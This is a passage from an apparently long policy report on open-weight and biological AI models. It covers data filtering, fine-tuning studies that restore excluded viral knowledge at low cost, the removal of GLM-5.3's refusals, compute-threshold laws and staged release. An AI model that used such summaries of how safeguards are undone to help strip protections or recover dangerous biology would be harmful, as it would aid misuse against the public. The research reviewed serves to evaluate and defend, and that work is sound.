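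Ekins and his co-authors withheld the details of the method, and he refused White House officials' request for the list of molecules. In later slides, Ekins asks whether anyone should have done the work.

### Models that learn from molecules and genomes

A chatbot learns mostly from text, so it can explain what a virus is or summarise a paper about one, while a scientific model learns from the molecules themselves. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a genome is a much longer string of the letters A, C, G and T. During training, a protein model typically fills in letters that the developer has hidden, and a genome model predicts the next letter. Both learn which combinations occur in nature. If a mutation produces a combination that the model rates as very unlikely, the mutation probably damages the protein. The same ability helps researchers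 design vaccines and find the causes of inherited disease.

Such models can be very small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has about 93 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as Qwen3.8 27B. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large, general biological models on specific tasks.

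The best-known large model of this kind is Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced with its partners in February 2025. The table compares its two main versions with protein models that researchers trained in 2026 to test a safeguard. Training compute is estimated in the usual way, at six FLOP per parameter per token, counting each letter as one token.

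| Model | Parameters | Letters in training | Training compute | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest test model (proteins) | 8 million | 315 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.02 GB |
| Largest test model (proteins) | 3 billion | 315 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 GB |
| Evo 2 7B (genomes) | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 14 GB |
| Evo 2 40B (genomes) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 GB |

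*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* exaggerates when it says the larger Evo 2 has reached the scale of the most powerful language models. Training that model took about four times as much computation as training the largest LLaMA of 2023, but only a tenth as much as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The protein models would fit on an ordinary laptop, but Evo 2's developers wrote its software for Nvidia chips, so even the smaller version usually runs on a workstation or a rented server.

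In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used versions of Evo, a genome model, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. *From prompts to genomes*, from October 2026, warns against treating a plausible sequence as a working organism, since a genome must also copy itself, switch its genes on at the right time and suit its host. The Evo results support both sides of the debate, because the model produced new working viruses but only laboratory tests could distinguish them from the many more designs that failed.

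### Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data

Evo 2's developers planned to publish the weights, so they could not rely on a filter that checks each user's request. They left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. A model trained without these genomes should be poor at predicting how the viruses work. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, from July 2026, notes that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions for human viruses.

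According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, just 1.4% of the notable biological models that are not chatbots have any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

Excluding data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because the user has to put back knowledge that the model largely lacks. Removing refusals uncovers an ability the model already has. The genomes of most known viruses are public, however, and three groups of researchers tested how much fine-tuning it takes to restore that knowledge.

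Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the smaller Evo 2 on the kind of viral data its developers had left out. They then tested how closely its ranking of mutations in human viruses matched laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 29 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $87 at $3 an hour. This brought Evo 2 close to a protein model whose developers had not left out any viruses. But 0.164 is a weak relationship, so the fine-tuning mostly restored an already poor ability.

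The model's learning about some viruses carried over quickly to closely related species, but poorly or not at all to more distant relatives. An attacker would therefore need data on something close to the virus of interest.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen. It scored 0.6 on a test of recognising mutations that help a virus evade immunity, where guessing gives 0.5.

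Neither study could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data, because no such version exists. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained their own protein models. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins, and compared each pair.

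The exclusion worked as intended at first. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered agreement with laboratory measurements by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins and made almost no difference for other proteins. The effect was larger in bigger models because they would have benefited more from the missing data. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss, while some other families had hardly any measurable loss.

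Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance:

| Parameters | Computation to restore performance | Cost at $4 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | about $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | about $15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | $47–79 |

Training the largest model from scratch would cost about $19,000 at the same price, so restoring the missing ability took less than half a percent of the original computation. The cost of restoring it rises faster than the size of the model. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the size grew twentyfold and the cost grew between 30 and 80 times. If that trend continued, restoring the ability in a model ten times larger would cost at most a few thousand dollars. That would not deter a determined group, though it would deter a curious student.

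These prices leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, and the salary of someone who knows how to do it. The team also trained each model only once and used a single design, which performs fairly poorly on viruses compared with other protein models. More importantly, the tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how a change in such a score relates to the danger of a biological attack.

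GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving out data slows or deters misuse but does not block it. It also raises the possibility that AI systems that write and run code could do the fine-tuning for people who lack the skill.

### An index of 57 biological tools

Governments need some way to decide which AI tools for biology to examine first. In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index to help them choose. The researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, mostly by searching the scientific literature (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, identified 367 that might be among the most advanced, and chose 57 of those for a full assessment.

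Each tool's score combined how useful its abilities would be to someone developing a weapon and how mature and easy to obtain the tool was.

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download and change them. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the previous 18 months.

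The 23% covers only the 57 tools the researchers picked for being advanced and relevant to misuse, though news reports and talks often quote it as if it described biological AI in general. The share among all 1,131 tools is probably much lower. Availability also counts towards the score, which makes it less surprising that most Red tools are open. The researchers judged the tools without testing whether any would help someone make a weapon, so a Red rating is only a reason to look more closely. Zakaria recommends such tests as an urgent next step.

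The index also covers only one point in time, and the field changes quickly. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that will automatically search for new tools and update their ratings. Its public website will carry summaries, while trusted government users will see the details. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools before releasing them.

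### Whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory

Using a biological model takes training that most people lack. A beginner might get further by asking a chatbot for help. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this using general language models, not biological models like Evo 2.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scores from experts with internet access were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The language models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

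The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

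| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only about four people in the first group and five in the second completed the workflow, a difference well within chance. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further on the tasks they failed. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect for mid-2025 models, but a moderate effect remains possible.

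The difference between the two studies makes sense because a chatbot can answer a written question directly, but a person in a laboratory also has to handle the equipment, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. Biologists usually learn these skills by working alongside someone experienced.

The trial is also relevant to laptops, because small models now perform as well as some of the large ones of that period. A local model in late 2026 would probably help a novice about as much as the trial's chatbots did, or somewhat less because small models store fewer specialised facts. The best hosted models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result may not hold for them.

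### Cheap models and expensive laboratories

People who worry most about biological models stress how easily these models spread. Zakaria argues that developers can build many of them with modest computing power and public data, in dozens of countries with different laws. Restrictions on exporting advanced chips therefore have little effect, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Software that combines a chatbot's planning with a biological model's predictions could also reduce the need for expertise. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers of this kind the most immediate risk. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, also concentrates on AI agents that operate biological tools.

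Sceptics reply that the design was never the hardest part. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the evidence at the time did not support the popular fears, and called for research on the whole chain of steps, including materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities. A separate RAND report notes that biological tools generally require specialised expertise. The models are also still poor at predicting how a pathogen causes disease, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which discusses a report by the US National Academies.

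The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports the sceptics. The cult had trained scientists, a purpose-built chemical plant and tens of millions of dollars, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s harmed hardly anyone. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people and injured many more, but the cult had planned for far worse. It was using substances that were already well known, so a list of new molecules would not have solved its problems.

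On present evidence, a scientific model on a laptop adds little to what an untrained person could do. It could be more useful to a government weapons programme or a group with its own laboratory, which can make and test its designs. Such groups can also afford to rent a server or train their own model, so the low price matters less to them than public access to the software.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Skill and equipment are barriers today, but companies are automating laboratories, and AI agents are getting better at planning experiments. If those barriers fall, models that developers have already published will become more dangerous without anyone changing them. But withholding new models now would hinder the researchers who use these tools to develop vaccines and treatments, and they greatly outnumber the people who would misuse them.

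## Why rules for frontier developers do not reach small models

The new laws on advanced AI place their heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. On rented H100 chips at $3 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million and 10²⁶ about $210 million. Most models that fit on a laptop take less compute than these thresholds to train, and fine-tuning one for $20 uses about a millionth of the lower threshold.

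Legislators chose training compute as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts and because few companies can afford large amounts of it. Both reasons still hold for the largest models. But a law based on training compute does little to regulate a small model, even one that can do what only a large model could do three years earlier.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Effect on an open-weight release |
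|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | in force | guide figure of 10²³ FLOP | applies, with fewer duties if the licence is fully open |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | in force | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | applies in full |
| California, SB 53 | in force | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | applies above the line |
| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | applies above both lines |
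| US executive order of June 2026 | voluntary | the most capable models | government may examine the model up to 30 days earlier |
| FRONTIER Act | bill in Congress | the largest developers and most advanced models | government could block it |
| MONITOR Act | bill in Congress | advanced models | developer would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | frontier models | government could block it, and the developer would be liable for some harm afterwards |

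The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

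Providers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the EU AI Act's documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption ends once a model is classed as a systemic risk. A foreign developer falls under the Act just by offering a model file for download in the EU.

California's SB 53 requires any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled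 from a frontier model, but only if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The final training run for s1, the distilled reasoning model described earlier, cost far less, at about $21.

Congress has not passed a law comparable to California's SB 53, so Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying it to matter well beyond the state. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to their best models but states that it does not require licensing. The government went further that same month, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

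Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. FRONTIER sets no binding safety standards. Its original version, introduced in July, scaled developers' duties to their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

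All three could stop an American company from publishing the weights of a frontier model if the government acts before the files are online. They would have much less power over a Chinese developer with no American business. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and they could remain liable after publishing the weights. This liability would probably not cover a fraudster's use of a downloaded model, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

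### An 8-billion-parameter model under the EU rules

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its training compute is

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is seven times the Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model, so the developer has to meet the basic duties. It is also about a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk, so the developer does not have to test the model for dangerous abilities or report incidents. The Commission's own examples are similar. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* lists eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained using 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

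Now suppose a small business fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The Commission presumes that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The business would have to use 500,000 times as much compute to reach this line, which would raise its spending on rented chips from about $1 to about $500,000. If it could not find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission's guidelines would let it use a third of 10²³ FLOP as the line instead, and it would still be about 70,000 times below. A modifier who crossed the line would only have to document the changes and the new training data.

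*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the one-third figure is a presumption and that the Commission decides case by case whether a change is significant. The rule suits ordinary businesses, which should not need a compliance department to adapt a model for sorting invoices. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for $4,400, which buys roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of what the rule would require even for the 8-billion-parameter model.

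A laptop model can still cross the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as model size. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 62 trillion tokens, roughly three and a half times as many as Qwen used for its 2024 models. Distillation makes this less likely. The Act counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, but it does not mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher model.

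### How quickly a capability drops below the line

The same capability also becomes cheaper to train each year. If developers need only a sixth as much compute each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the time for a hundredfold fall is

ln(100) ÷ ln(6) = 2.6 years

A capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would then take 10²³. A developer could achieve it with a model that would not even count as general-purpose under the Commission's guide figure.

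The sixfold estimate is at the high end of those in common use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an article from February 2026, collects three lower ones:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | about 4 times | 3.3 years |
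| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 years |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, used the price of running models rather than the cost of training them. But even at the slowest rate, a capability would move from one line to the other in less than five years.

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more large models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶.

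Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold for every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But the threshold would rise as the largest training runs grew, leaving small models further below it every year.

### Is compute still a useful proxy for risk?

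Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to build rules on. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models soon outperformed, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Llama used only a fifth as much compute.

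Compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses when it answers, and none of those reviewed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attaches any duty to it. The paper suggests that a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by training one with 10²⁴ and letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. The numbers are only an illustration, but reasoning does improve performance. Qwen3.8 27B, for instance, scores much higher with reasoning on than with it off.

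Puri agrees with Hooker and adds that all the models in his simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns fall below the EU's compute threshold. He accepts that limits on compute can curb harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. But a campaign the size of the Brexit one needs very little compute, and designing a pathogen might also need very little.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts but dispute what follows from them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, regard a threshold as a first filter that regulators can use to identify the few models that deserve a closer look. Test results then determine what the developer has to do. For this purpose, the measure only has to be cheap, hard to manipulate and available early, and training compute is all three. They also recommend updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology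 changes.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give a different defence of rules for large developers in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better training methods help small developers reach existing capabilities, but they also help large developers reach new ones. The companies with the most compute should therefore still be the first to encounter a new danger. If the law requires them to look for it and report it, governments and other companies have time to prepare before cheaper models pose the same danger.

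Hacking is a good example of this early warning, because selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws months before GLM-5.3 became available. But a warning is only useful if someone can act on it in time, and the lag in hacking is now four to seven months. A warning also helps less when there is no flaw to fix. Knowing in advance that image models would soon run on laptops would not have protected the people whose faces appear in fake nudes.

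The argument applies less well to biology. The genome model Evo 2 came from a research institute rather than a frontier developer, and even its larger version is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered the larger Evo 2, but not the 3-billion-parameter protein models that regained knowledge of viruses for less than $80.

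In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the training after the first stage and calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on tracking compute. One commenter points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

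If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law does not require a report when the company releases a Claude model below the threshold. Thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore already miss some models close to the frontier, which is also a problem for Heim and Koessler's filter. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to catch these models. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but his disclosure shows that outsiders cannot reliably tell which models a threshold covers. Ansari found that American, European and British rules all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

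### Why governments cannot simply lower the line

Lowering the training threshold would quickly bring in people nobody intends to regulate. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover any group that spends about $200,000 on rented chips. A threshold of 10²¹ would cover a university project costing about $2,000 but still miss s1, whose final run took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Even the EU's present threshold is controversial in the United States. In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that uses the same threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, to class models as frontier systems. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks invests in technology companies and has an interest in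 light rules, but Kumar and Manning's forecast supports him on the numbers.

Puri asked whether a limit on the computation used to run models would work better. He estimated how much computation five ordinary kinds of work require and compared that with the amount his simulated attacks require. The last row below is a calculation from his assumptions about the Brexit campaign: 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters.

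| Work | Amount | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing calls | 20 staff, 8 hours | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Screening email for phishing | 1,000 staff, 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Recognising objects from a driverless car | 4 hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Predicting protein shapes with AlphaFold | 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Training a recommendation engine | one run | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP |
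| Writing the posts for a Brexit-sized campaign | 15 to 30 days | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Puri's figures do not support his conclusion that every legitimate workload needs more computation than any of the attacks. Transcribing calls and screening email appear to need far less than writing the posts. Part of the problem is an arithmetic mistake. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens a day receive 10 million tokens in total, not the 800,000 that Puri used. Correcting this raises the email figure to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, about the same as the smallest version of the campaign needs.

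His practical conclusion still holds, because it only requires the two groups to overlap. A limit low enough to stop the propagandist would also stop a laboratory studying proteins and a shop training software to recommend products. A laptop performing 10 trillion operations a second reaches 10¹⁷ FLOP in less than three hours, so the limit would have to apply to nearly every modern computer, and someone would have to monitor them all. A regulator could not tell the propagandist from the laboratory by counting operations, because they differ in what they do with the output.

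### Rules based on capability tests or company size

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the alternatives because it is an open-weight model with a proven ability to build exploits. Z.ai has published enough about GLM-5, an earlier model of nearly the same size, for a rough estimate of its training compute. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later training will have added to that, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below the EU's threshold, but it is probably well below the American thresholds.

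A rule based on company size would probably not cover Z.ai either. Its revenue in 2024 was about $43 million, so it would have had to grow more than elevenfold in a year to pass California's $500 million threshold. Revenue is a poor guide to danger for companies that give their models away. Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose using a company's annual spending on AI research and development instead, with $1 billion as a possible threshold.

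Rules based on a developer's size have an advantage over compute thresholds because they can cover everything a large developer does, including an efficient model trained with little compute and a small model published for laptops. Alibaba and Google both release such models, and both are well above any likely size limit. SB 53 loses much of this advantage because its revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Rules for large companies also don't apply to a person who fine-tunes a published model at home.

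Capability tests come closer to what people fear. A regulator could require extra safeguards for any model that builds working exploits, no matter who trained it or how. Such a rule would cover GLM-5.3. But Puri says that tests soon become outdated and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. The tests are also expensive. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox alone, and Hugging Face hosted over two million models in 2025, so a regulator would need a cheap way to choose which models to test. Heim and Koessler's first filter is one candidate.

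Tests of open-weight models before release also have to measure how capable a model is after someone has removed its refusals and fine-tuned it for a harmful task. A tester who measured only how often the original GLM-5.3 refuses would learn little about the altered versions that criminals can download.

Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability tests. It is the error a model makes in predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods and data as well as more compute, so efficiency gains do not undermine loss limits the way they undermine compute limits. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their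 programming skill, and a regulator would still have to get the figure from the developer.

The EU already has a form of capability rule. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission might be able to use this power on GLM-5.3, which trailed the frontier by only a few months. It can also consider how many registered business users a model has, but a model run locally has no registered users.

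A standard based on similarity to the most advanced models rises as those models improve, even though the ability needed to cause many kinds of harm stays the same. By the time a laptop model can build an exploit for an unpatched browser, the most advanced models will be able to do much more, so the laptop model will not be similar enough to them to be covered. A capability rule would cover the laptop model only if the law named the dangerous ability and kept the standard fixed.

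## Where control is still possible

No one can recall a model from a criminal's laptop, but a model alone seldom causes harm. Before the criminal can download it, a developer has to train and publish it, and a website usually has to store the file. The criminal then needs a victim, a way to collect money or, for a biological weapon, a laboratory. Someone can intervene at each step, and interventions after the download also work against models that already run offline.

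| Point | Who can act | Measure | Effect on a model already on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | developer | leave out dangerous material, make safeguards harder to remove | lasts until someone undoes it |
| Release | developer or government | delay, tests with partners | none |
| Download | model host | remove the file | none |
| Rented server | cloud company | check customers' identity | none |
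| Possession and use | police and courts | ban tools made for abuse | works if police find the tool |
| Laboratory supplies | DNA manufacturers | check orders and customers | works |
| Target | software makers, banks, platforms | faster updates, payment checks | works |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model never learns it. Filtering worked poorly for protein models: Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing ability for less than $80. Restoring the missing knowledge has taken longer in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that might help someone develop a weapon.

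The filter first searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these words went to a small AI model that classified the content as dangerous or not. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two, so this second step used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version removed every document with at least two listed words, without using the model.

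On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their general knowledge did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

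That is still cheap to undo with fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips and would have cost $85 to $170 at 2025 rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle, because an attacker would need expert help to collect truly dangerous material.

A filtered model can also use a dangerous document that someone pastes into the conversation. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who has found such a document can read it without a model's help.

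Filtering training data works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. It has done little to prevent toxic language, which requires no special knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained without any text about software flaws would also be bad at programming.

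Customers may object to filtering too. In November 2022 Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2 of its image model, Stable Diffusion. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and within weeks the company released a version with a looser filter.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Two newer methods try to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Both studies used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

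Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the harmless text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

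In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and also trained the model to be bad at predicting them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
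|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio looks impressive, but the cost remains tiny. Fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes

6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

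A laptop performing 10 trillion operations a second would finish in about 22 minutes, compared with one minute for the model that was only filtered. The method may work better on larger models, since the ratio grew with size, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test any as large as the 27-billion-parameter models people now run on laptops. The suppressed model also lost some knowledge of biology, though much less than it lost of medicine.

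These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because predicting medical prose is easier than answering expert questions. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removing them more difficult. Developers also cannot add these protections to copies of older models that people already have.

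### Z.ai's two-week delay

In a staged release, a developer gives a few people access to a model before publishing it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing larger and larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company explains in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai gave selected partners early access while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. These included training the model to refuse malicious tasks and using separate programs to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users.

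Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

The delay did little to stop misuse, since Anthropic's researchers still got past the model's refusals easily. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

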